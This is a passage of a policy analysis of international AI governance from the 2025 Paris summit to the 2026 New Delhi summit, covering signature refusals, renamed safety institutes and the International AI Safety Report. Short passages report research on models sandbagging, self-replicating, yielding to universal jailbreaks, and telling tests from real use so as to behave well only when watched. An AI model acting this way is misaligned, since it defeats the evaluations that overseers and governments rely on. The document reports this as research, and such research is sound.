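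A second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, followed on 23 January. It made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy, directed agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order, and called for an action plan. Neither of Trump's orders singled out the reporting rules for frontier models. Most of Biden's order had concerned other subjects, and the reporting rules were revoked along with the rest. This was a serious practical loss for the norm, but neither order explicitly rejected the reasoning behind it.

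Vice President JD Vance came closer to an explicit rejection in Paris on 11 February. Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, told the assembled leaders that his subject was "AI opportunity", not the AI safety that had given the Bletchley summit its name. He made four main points:

- The United States would keep its lead in AI and be the preferred partner of other countries.
- "Excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
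- AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship.
- AI policy should favour workers, whose productivity it would raise.

Vance put the most energy into the second point. He criticised the EU's rules on online content and data protection, and said the administration would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He said the coming action plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". In the best-known line of the speech, he said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

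Vance also argued that those who most want strict rules are often companies that already dominate the market, and that when such a company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whom it would benefit. Critics had made the same complaint about the 2023 letters. In *The Paris AI Summit*, an essay from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green agree that Vance's question is a good one but doubt the administration's sincerity. They argue that a government worried about dominant companies would also enforce competition law vigorously, and they saw signs that this one was retreating from that. They add that the Paris statement, which Washington declined to sign, includes a promise to avoid market concentration.

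Vance did acknowledge some danger in his speech. Towards the end he said that some safety concerns remained, though he wanted to focus on opportunity. He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse and to stop adversaries from acquiring "AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". So he accepted that advanced AI could endanger a whole population, at least in hostile hands. His remedy was to deny the technology to rivals, and he warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian regimes. That left little room for the cooperation the norm requires, at least with China.

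The United States gave no official reason for not signing. CSIS reports objections to the statement's emphasis on multilateral bodies and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that American officials had insisted that the text not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final statement refers to the United Nations and the environment but not to existential risk. If the report was accurate, the Americans got only one of the omissions they wanted, and the French, who had put up banners about science fiction, would probably have left out existential risk anyway. Vance's speech can have had little influence on the wording, because the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a note to EU governments,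 shows that those governments had a text ready for adoption by 7 February.

### The British refusal

Explaining why Britain had not signed, a government spokesperson told the BBC that ministers agreed with much of the statement but felt that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did too little to address "harder questions" about national security. Five months later Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister answering a House of Lords question on the subject, repeated these reasons almost word for word in a letter. She added that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, and still intended to introduce AI legislation.

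Many observers did not believe this was the full explanation. Tasioulas and colleagues attributed the decision to alignment with the United States and an existing preference for lighter rules than the EU's. UKAI, a British trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it would help the country work closely with American partners. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with. A Downing Street spokesman, quoted in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025), insisted that "this isn't about the US" and said that the statement did not reflect British policy on either opportunity or security.

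Campos and Touzet read the refusal more generously. They thought it could show a willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy, since Britain was still funding its institute and safety research. Britain had also staked much of its digital diplomacy on AI safety, according to the commentary published by eTrade for all, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer's absence from Paris suggested unease with the new direction.

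The complaint about national security has substance, because the statement leaves out weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Ministers also still used the language of the norm. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". Days after the summit, the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, which fits the same emphasis on national security.

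The complaint about governance is less convincing. Britain had signed the Bletchley Declaration and the leaders' declaration in Seoul, and neither offered much more "practical clarity" than the Paris text. The obvious alternative explanation is the change of government in Washington. By February 2025 Britain wanted good relations with the new administration and was facing new US steel tariffs. It could easily have declined to sign both because it found the statement weak on security and because it wanted to avoid standing apart from the United States.

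### What the missing signatures reveal

The Paris statement barely mentioned the norm that states should manage catastrophic risks from frontier AI, so neither the 58 countries' signatures nor the two refusals showed whether a government supported it. Headlines still treated the refusals as a blow to international cooperation on AI safety, and Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told the BBC that Britain risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe AI.

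Britain would very likely have signed a stronger text that dealt with weapons and loss of control, since it had written such a text before and complained that the declaration left these subjects out. The United States would very likely have refused, to judge from the speech, the revocation and the reported demand about existential risk. Both governments signed the declaration in New Delhi a year later, which suggests that neither had come to oppose summit declarations in general.

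Britain justified its refusal by appealing to dangers that states ought to address. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, this is mild evidence that the norm still influenced Britain. The American case is harder to classify in Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms. Vance argued that worrying about safety was the wrong priority, that regulation would do harm, and that those who asked for it were serving themselves, but he did not deny that governments have a duty to prevent catastrophes. Strictly, each argument disputes only how the duty applies, but together they would leave it with almost nothing to apply to. This fits Bloomfield's warning that opponents can keep a norm weak without ever disputing its principle.

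Campos and Touzet report that the French hosts played down "exaggerated anxieties" about AI, much as Bloomfield's antipreneurs begin by denying that there is a problem. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls a speaker telling delegates in an opening address that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. CSIS thought that the Trump administration agreed with Macron's shift away from rights and risks, and found that leaders had substantially downplayed safety in their speeches. Macron did answer Vance by defending regulation, but the argument quoted by the BBC, "We need these rules for AI to move forward", treats rules as a condition of progress and does not mention catastrophe.

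The choice of agenda and the change of policy in Washington therefore weakened the norm more than the two missing signatures did. Even if both governments had signed, the text would still have lacked substance on frontier risk, and Biden's order would still have been revoked.

### The argument over the agenda

The organisers had a serious case for a broader summit. Many had complained that Bletchley was too narrow, and France did more than Britain or South Korea to address this complaint. Chappaz told legislators in March that such a transformative technology could not be left to a few large companies and had to benefit countries without AI companies of their own. France had therefore invited governments from all over the world, not only those of countries that build well-known models. The summit launched Current AI, a public-private foundation with an initial €400 million for open tools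 and public-interest projects. It also launched a coalition with the United Nations and the EU to reduce AI's environmental impact. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", according to the United Nations.

Tasioulas and fellow academics praised the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric and towards human rights, sustainability and work, but still thought the summit a missed opportunity because democracies had failed to agree on regulation. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that politicians had adopted the term "AI safety" because it was malleable, and they were embarrassed to endorse fears of extinction but afraid to dismiss them.

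France's position also differed in principle from the catastrophic-risk norm on what governments should regulate. Chappaz described the philosophy of the EU's AI Act, and France's position when it was negotiated, as controlling the uses of AI and not the technology itself. On that view, a hospital's diagnostic system needs rules because of what the hospital does with it. The catastrophic-risk norm focuses on the model itself, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it. A government that holds strictly to the French principle has little reason to test frontier models.

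The critics were mostly people who had supported the earlier summits. Bengio said the science showed major risks on a timescale that required leaders to take them much more seriously, and that "the summit missed this opportunity", quoted in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Campos and Touzet called the event a setback for global AI risk management. The Future of Life Institute went further and urged countries not to sign.

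Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called Paris a "missed opportunity". In a statement published by Anthropic, he expected AI systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2030 at the latest. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure the risks from weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous systems. Vance's question about who benefits applies to this proposal, since Anthropic already had such a plan and would have to do little more to comply with a rule requiring one. But a duty to publish is less burdensome than a licence requirement, and it would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. Amodei also wanted democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian countries, so even a leading critic of the summit supported both the norm and the competition that had helped to displace it.

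Experts were free to discuss catastrophic risk, and many did so that week. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with company and civil society members, told Axios that "the right conversations" were taking place among the right people. She was right, but the norm concerns what states do, and these conversations did not commit any state to act.

The case for inclusion also does not explain why catastrophic risk was dropped. The statement lists the United Nations, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and the G20 among the bodies already working on AI. Several of these already covered development and ethics, but the summit was the only forum for frontier risk. France could have kept a session on the scientific report and the company frameworks without excluding anyone. Nor did present harms clearly gain from the change. Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion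 of them "notably muted" as well, and CSIS noted that Macron's account of the European model emphasised intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children, with little about fundamental rights or safety. Concerns about both catastrophic risk and present harms got in the way of the summit's economic purpose.

The safety researchers disagreed about what to do next. Campos and Touzet preferred future summits with two tracks, one on governing frontier AI and the other on its benefits, with a new forum as the fallback. They saw an encouraging precedent in the 1955 Geneva conference, where scientists from rival blocs discussed civilian nuclear power, making it easier for their governments to discuss the dangers. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake to steer the Indian summit back towards Bletchley's goals, because combining them with inclusion and growth would weaken all three.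 He thought a process confined to the most advanced models would also suit the Trump administration better, because it would not need broad regulation. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits, and would rather concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies.

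## The renamed safety institutes and the scientific report, 2025–2026

The leaders in Paris left the AI safety institutes out of their statement, but the institutes kept working. Over the next ten months, governments took the word "safety" out of the names of the two oldest institutes and of the network that linked them:

- 14 February 2025: Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute.
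- 3 June 2025: the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- December 2025: the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Norms become established partly through officials' daily work, so an institute's staff, budget and tests are better evidence about the catastrophic-risk norm than its name. This evidence is much more complete for Britain than for the United States.

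### Britain: from safety to security

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference, three days after the Paris summit closed. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

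The institute's original testing areas included bias but not freedom of speech. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) argued that the new name better described what the team had always concentrated on, and that other parts of the department were dealing with discrimination. His account is mostly fair, though it plays down a real cut in the institute's scope. The wording also resembles Vance's complaints in Paris about ideological bias and censorship, but Kyle did not cite American opinion as a reason. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute and others feared a pivot from safety to national security.

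The announcement's examples all involved people misusing AI and omitted loss of control, the other danger named at Bletchley. Kyle raised it in his statement to Parliament and in a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. In the letter, Kyle (2025) cited Bengio's scientific report on the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves" and wrote that Britain could not ignore them. He also told the institute to test models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly.

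UK AISI, which kept its initials when it was renamed, continued to work on loss of control. In August 2024, before the change, it was planning "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, for models more advanced than any that existed. These were to focus on loss of control and autonomy. After the renaming, the institute's first grant fund offered researchers up to £200,000 for work that included the oversight and control of highly capable systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) also lists a benchmark the institute built that year for early signs that a model can replicate itself, and its trials of ways to detect "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities during a test.

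Adam Beaumont, who ran the institute, said it had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. In biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic, his staff found dozens of weaknesses, including "universal jailbreaks", techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The institute continued to research AI's social effects after its work on bias ended, and published a study in *Science*, with over 76,000 participants, on how AI persuades people.

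In December 2025 UK AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public account of two years of testing. Performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. To judge scientific knowledge, the institute compared models with people who had doctorates or similar experience. These experts scored 38% on its biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. A model first beat the biology experts in 2024, later models far outscored them, and performance in chemistry was catching up quickly. Because answering exam questions does not show an ability to run experiments, the institute also tested whether models could write laboratory protocols and work out why a procedure had failed. Governments at Bletchley had promised to find out what frontier models could do, and the UK was now doing so and publishing the results.

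The institute also grew. On an older version of its website, UK AISI claimed more than 30 technical staff. By June 2026 it reported over 100, with £66 million a year in funding, access to leading models before their release, and priority on public supercomputers. That October ministers promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). By then UK AISI was publishing cyber tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download, including Chinese ones. Those tests matter because no Chinese company had joined the testing arrangement at Bletchley, and UK AISI can test open-weight models without their developers' consent.

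The institute still needs developers' consent to test unreleased models, and it has no power over what developers do after the tests. Peers debated this in the House of Lords in June 2026, in a session transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister said that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations to test Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. A peer replied that the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have the legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister did not dispute the account, but said that regulators in each sector were best placed to manage the risks. British officials had tested the models and advised companies on defending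 themselves, but by the time of the debate American export controls had made both models unavailable worldwide.

A month later the government broke up the science department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* records the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister. The move brought the institute nearer to the centre of power, although the same reorganisation put the Cabinet Office in charge of spreading AI through the civil service. UK AISI's *AI Security Institute* now gives its official mission as providing governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", with no mention of security. Ministers have also begun using the word "safety" again. In September 2026 Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became its vice-chair, and the Cabinet Office praised her work on "AI safety and security" in *Dr Jade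 Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Two months later the institute wrote directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter as UK AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

### The United States: standards, innovation and rivals

The American renaming came with a much sharper change in language. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it under President Trump's direction. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The charge was odd because the institute wrote guidance and tested models by agreement with their developers.

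Lutnick kept the part of the institute that tested for weapons and cyberattacks. CAISI would stay within NIST, make voluntary agreements with companies, and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also serve as industry's main point of contact in the government for such testing. Several of its other tasks were national ones:

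- comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries, and assessing the state of international competition;
- looking for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments;
- helping to secure American dominance of international AI standards.

The list omits loss of control, which Biden's 2023 order had covered. The word "demonstrable" makes the omission look deliberate, since the evidence for loss of control was still mostly indirect in 2025, but "such as" leaves staff some room to study it. The statement also omits the 2023 plan for the institute to set standards for authenticating AI-generated content. It doesn't mention working with similar institutes in allied countries, and instead gives the institute the job of representing American interests abroad.

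The institute continued to test models under Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements with it in August 2024, under Biden. MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the new administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering tests before release and joint research (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Together, the agreements gave the Trump administration early access to models from five of the main American developers.

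The centre did this with little money. In a recent annual budget, Congress gave it $10 million, a fraction of what its British counterpart receives. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish it permanently in law, told FedScoop that it probably needs close to $100 million a year. Trump's science adviser also supports increasing its funding.

By late October 2026 the administration had renamed the centre again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's job much as Lutnick had, but with "SI" in place of "AI", so the new name does not signal a new focus on superintelligence. The same month Scale, an AI company, published DualChem, a test it had developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says the test is meant to help government agencies judge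 the risk that models pose in chemistry.

Soon afterwards the Associated Press reported that the centre was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). MeriTalk had described Chris Fall as the centre's newly appointed director only six months earlier. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department.

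White House interest could mean that someone powerful is finally reading the test results. It could also pressure staff to produce the findings the president's advisers want, and outsiders have little chance of telling which is happening without published research. The lack of published research also affects other governments. Under the norm, states should share what they learn about these models, and most of the leading models are American.

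### The network: same members, different name

The institutes had launched their network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, about two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most had joined the testing arrangement at Bletchley, and Kenya is the main addition. China, India and Brazil are not members.

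The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four priorities in its mission statement: researching the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, developing common practices for testing it, agreeing on how to interpret the results, and helping countries at all levels of development take part. It qualified each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". It referred to "potential global risks" but did not name weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so the text was already less specific than the ministers' statement from Seoul six months earlier.

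Members confirmed the new name in December 2025 at a meeting in San Diego, held alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the official reason, which is that the network's priorities had evolved and the science of measurement had to keep pace with AI. This explains the addition of "measurement" but not the removal of "safety". The British and American institutes had both already dropped that word, and Washington probably would not have wanted to stay in a body named after something Vance had mocked. Canada and Singapore, which are also members, still call their own bodies AI safety institutes.

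No member left, and Britain became the network's coordinator. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress", and the announcement linked trust to adoption, new jobs and opportunities for business. British ministers had made the same argument for their original taskforce in April 2023, before catastrophic risk became its purpose.

Most of the network's joint work since then has been on how to run a good test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out what members agreed in San Diego. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. They should test in several languages, because a safeguard that works in one may fail in another. When testing the limits of what a model can do,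 they should work hard to draw out its best performance, because a dangerous ability may go unnoticed if nobody asks in the right way.

Participants disagreed about whether evaluations should use a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the ability being measured could lead to real harm. A testing body set up to manage catastrophic risk would normally start from such a theory, because a score on a biology test does not by itself show how a model could contribute to harm. Some participants pointed out that many evaluations do not measure risk at all. That is true of public benchmarks, but such evaluations have little to do with the reasons governments gave for founding the institutes.

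The members met again in Seoul in 2026, during a machine-learning conference, and finished their first joint guidance document. As UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes, it helps outside evaluators to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, bring out a model's abilities and track down errors. Three members also published papers on the open questions:

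- Singapore's institute explained how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and users, as well as the model inside it.
- Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, while holding back details about weapons, cyberattacks and ways around safeguards.
- France's institute advised evaluators with little money to begin by asking which decision a test will inform, and what result would change that decision.

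The members plan to work next on AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. All this work is useful because one government can rely on another's findings only if it trusts the method behind them. But a member could follow the guidance fully without ever testing for a dangerous ability, sharing a result or acting on one.

### The scientific report

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, has involved far more countries than the network. UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* records contributions from 30 countries, the UN and the EU. Governments nominate advisers but, unlike with the summaries of the UN's climate reports, do not approve the text line by line. A government that backs an edition is therefore supporting the exercise without endorsing every finding.

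The International AI Safety Report appeared in an interim edition in May 2024 and a first full edition in January 2025. Two short updates followed that autumn, and a second full edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

The International AI Safety Report has been cautious about loss of control. Its first full edition reported broad agreement that existing systems could not cause it, but experts disagreed deeply about how likely it was in the years ahead. Some found it implausible, while others thought it likely, or so severe that even a small chance deserved attention. Kyle's warning about the models themselves was a fair use of the report, though he left out this disagreement. A year later, the report still did not conclude that current systems could escape human control, but it found them improving at the relevant skills, such as working for long periods without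 supervision.

The evidence on biological weapons was more concrete by the report's second edition. During 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such weapons. The second edition also found that models had become better at distinguishing a test from real use, so a dangerous ability might go undetected before release. This is a problem for every institute in the network, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass even a well-designed evaluation.

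The United States and China both nominated advisers for the first full edition of the scientific report. China and Britain were among the backers of the second edition, but Bengio confirmed on its release that the United States was not. The report was not binding and made no recommendations, so the United States would have given up very little by backing it. The US government had continued to test models at home while withdrawing from the only joint account of their dangers that also included China.

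### The same work, or a narrower duty?

Observers disagreed from the start about what the changes meant. MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the American institute's "core mission" was continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. Carvao (2025) thought the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

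MacKenzie's reading holds up well for testing. Trump had revoked Biden's order, and Lutnick could have closed the institute too, since its Democratic founder and the word "safety" in its name made it politically vulnerable. Presenting its work as national security and help for industry probably kept it open. The evidence is stronger in Britain, where the institute got more money, staff and models to test, and kept its research on loss of control.

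Carvao was closer to the truth about accountability. An American centre that no longer publishes its research, and whose officials have been drawn towards the White House, mainly serves one government. Governments also tend to share security work with allies. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from March 2026, the British minister Lloyd (2026) said that Britain's institute works "particularly closely with the UK's security partners" to share information about AI capabilities. This is sensible, because a detailed account of how to get weapons advice out of a model would help people who want to misuse it. But an engineered pathogen would also reach countries outside these partnerships, which learn only what the institutes choose to publish.

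The British institute publishes a good deal, and other governments use its free testing software, so calling it a security institute did not by itself turn a shared duty into a national one. The larger change was in the United States, where the government wanted its centre to learn about rivals' systems, influence standards and help reduce foreign rules. American officials still looked for the dangers listed at Bletchley, except loss of control.

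None of this work has yet produced agreement on what governments should do when a test goes badly. In late 2024 the British institute described the scientific report as a baseline and wrote that the next step was to "define tomorrow's red lines", the abilities that nobody should want a model to have. In the Lords debate of June 2026, a peer asked whether ministers would now have the institute draw up such lines and put them into law. The minister did not answer the question, saying only that developers respected the institute well before turning to computer chips.

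## New Delhi, February 2026: more signatures, less about risk

India hosted the fourth and by far the largest summit of the series, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi over five days in February 2026. Ninety countries eventually endorsed its declaration, including China, Russia and the two governments that had refused to sign in Paris, the United States and Britain. The declaration does not mention the risks of AI.

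### Putting access first

Fathom's *The Biggest AI Summit Yet* reports more than 250,000 registrations, while *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 600,000 people attended in person. About 150 had attended at Bletchley. Delegations came from more than 100 countries, and the venue was open to the public for the first couple of days. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, called this a deliberate effort to democratise the summit, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

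The organisers built the programme around three themes called "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups called "chakras". The groups covered human capital, inclusion, trusted AI (which included safety), resilience, science, access to AI resources, and social good.

India argued that most countries' main problem with AI is getting any benefit from it. Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India, a think tank that advised one of the summit's working groups, explain that developing countries tend to face the same difficulties, such as overstretched hospitals, uneven schooling and fragile farm supply chains. An AI tool that works in one country could therefore help in many others, but promising tools often never get past a trial. The summit's main response was the Global AI Impact Commons, an online collection of working projects that records what each achieved and what money,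 staff and technology it needed. One entry covers Adalat AI, a system used by Indian courts and now being tested in Africa, where some countries share India's common-law tradition.

Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist who chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI, defended the agenda more bluntly that June in a podcast, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). He accepted existential risk as a topic for people who do not depend on AI for basic services, but thought it wrong to open a conversation in the Global South by announcing "a 0.0001 percent existential risk". The number is rhetorical, but much of his argument depends on it, since a risk that small would be a strange priority for any country, rich or poor.

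Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, had given a different reason shortly before the summit. In Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, he said the safety of frontier models remained "on the table", but the conversation had moved on from Bletchley because "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". The worst had indeed not happened, but the Bletchley signatories had been worried mainly about models that did not exist yet. A week before the article appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

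A better argument for India's priorities is that few governments have a frontier developer in their jurisdiction. A duty to manage frontier risk gives them little to do at home, while a working diagnostic tool could help their patients this year. But their countries would still suffer from an engineered pathogen or a large cyberattack, and they have no control over the companies whose models might contribute to such an event, so they have a strong interest in what Washington and Beijing require of developers. A summit with 100 delegations would have been a good place to raise that interest, but the hosts did not do so.

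India also had commercial aims. Abhishek Singh listed "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world" among the summit's three goals. Companies announced more than $200 billion of investment, including $110 billion from Reliance Industries and $100 billion from Adani Enterprises, both Indian conglomerates. Perrigo (2026) reported in TIME, in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, that the summit, like the one in Paris, was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting. Some delegates doubted that the hosts were serious about development. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told Perrigo she was still waiting for a discussion of lost jobs.

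### What the signatories agreed

The official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has a preamble, a short section for each of the seven working groups, and a conclusion. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Anda Bologa correctly noted that the declaration "does not use 'risk' or 'safety' at all". It also omits the words "frontier", "harm" and "catastrophic", and does not mention weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or the earlier summits. Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in the four summit declarations and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi.

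A word count can mislead, because governments could have dealt with the same dangers in other terms. The only place where they might have done so is the section headed "Secure and Trusted AI". It starts from the premise that public trust in AI, and most of the benefit to society and the economy, depends on systems being secure and reliable. The signatories then note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", without saying what these are aspects of. Finally, they "recognize the importance" of four things:

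- security in AI systems;
- voluntary measures led by industry;
- technical solutions;
- policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest.

"Security in AI systems" most naturally means protecting a system from theft or tampering, which a bank needs as much as a frontier developer does. A government could read "potential security aspects" as covering bioweapons and cyberattacks, but the text doesn't require that reading. The section also commits nobody to action. The Bletchley signatories had at least resolved to act "as appropriate", while in New Delhi governments only recognised that some things are important. A state could honour that without testing a model, passing a law or sharing a finding.

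The security section's one practical product is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice, which comes with a guidance note on AI policy. According to *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a report by the consultancy DGA Group, it was originally called the "AI Safety Commons" and was renamed during negotiations. This happened before the summit opened. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that went to EU governments on 10 February, already has the new name and the final wording of the whole security section, so nothing that leaders or company heads said in New Delhi can have weakened that section.

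The rest of the declaration is just as undemanding. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages, and the signatories mostly "take note" of initiatives. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) objects that the declaration has guiding principles but no mechanism for holding anyone to them. The declaration is as undemanding on India's own priorities as it is on safety, since no government promised to pay for another country's computing power or to open its data.

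### Ninety countries

The number of endorsements grew after the summit, and press reports often confuse countries with organisations:

- 21 February 2026: 86 countries and two organisations, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported. The organisations were the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.
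- 24 February: 89 countries and the same two organisations, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives the combined total.
- Later: 90 countries and the two organisations, with Colombia the last to appear on the ministry's list.

The 90 countries include all the G7 members and all 27 members of the EU. Of the 28 that signed at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing. Russia, which did not sign at Bletchley, endorsed the text, as did Ukraine, Israel and Iran. But 90 countries are less than half of the UN's 193 members. Pakistan and South Africa, two of the larger developing countries, did not endorse the declaration, which India had presented as representing the developing world.

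This was the first summit text to pass the one-third share at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to tip. Its signatures cannot count towards the catastrophic-risk norm, because the text does not include that norm. They might count towards a different one, that countries should share the benefits of AI, but the summit's more specific documents suggest that support for it was weaker than the number of signatures implies. Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and organisations endorsed the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to computing power, data and models. Only 22 countries endorsed the guidance note. Some governments may be missing only because they did not take part in the relevant working groups. Still, Ravindran said that if his group had made the note prescriptive, "almost none" of its supporters would have backed it.

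### The American speech

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, led the American delegation and spoke on 20 February. The best-known line of his speech is "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that governance had to serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He approved of the summits' move from safety to action to impact but suspected that it was mostly cosmetic. He also complained that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

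Kratsios also argued to the developing countries in the audience that policies focused on "safety and speculative risks" protect the companies that already dominate the market and keep poorer countries from taking a full part in the AI economy. He offered those countries American technology, new lending programmes to help them buy it, and Peace Corps volunteers to help them use it. He still supported some regulation, saying that public trust required domestic rules on matters such as child protection and intellectual property, preferably written sector by sector.

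Kratsios's speech went further against the norm than Vance's had in Paris. Vance argued mainly about priorities and the costs of regulation, which are disputes over how the norm applies. Kratsios rejected international governance in principle. Under the norm, states should cooperate as well as act at home, so his position came close to what Deitelhoff and Zimmermann call a dispute over validity. It was not fully one, because governments can cooperate without a global authority and the United States had stayed in the network of testing institutes. Kratsios did not discuss bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, even though his government was still testing models for the first two.

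On the day he spoke, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) announced that the EU would endorse the declaration, and listed "strengthening global AI governance" among the commitments that the endorsement reaffirmed. The United States and the EU held opposite views on global governance, but both could sign because the text did not require them to agree on it.

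### Why the Paris refusals did not recur

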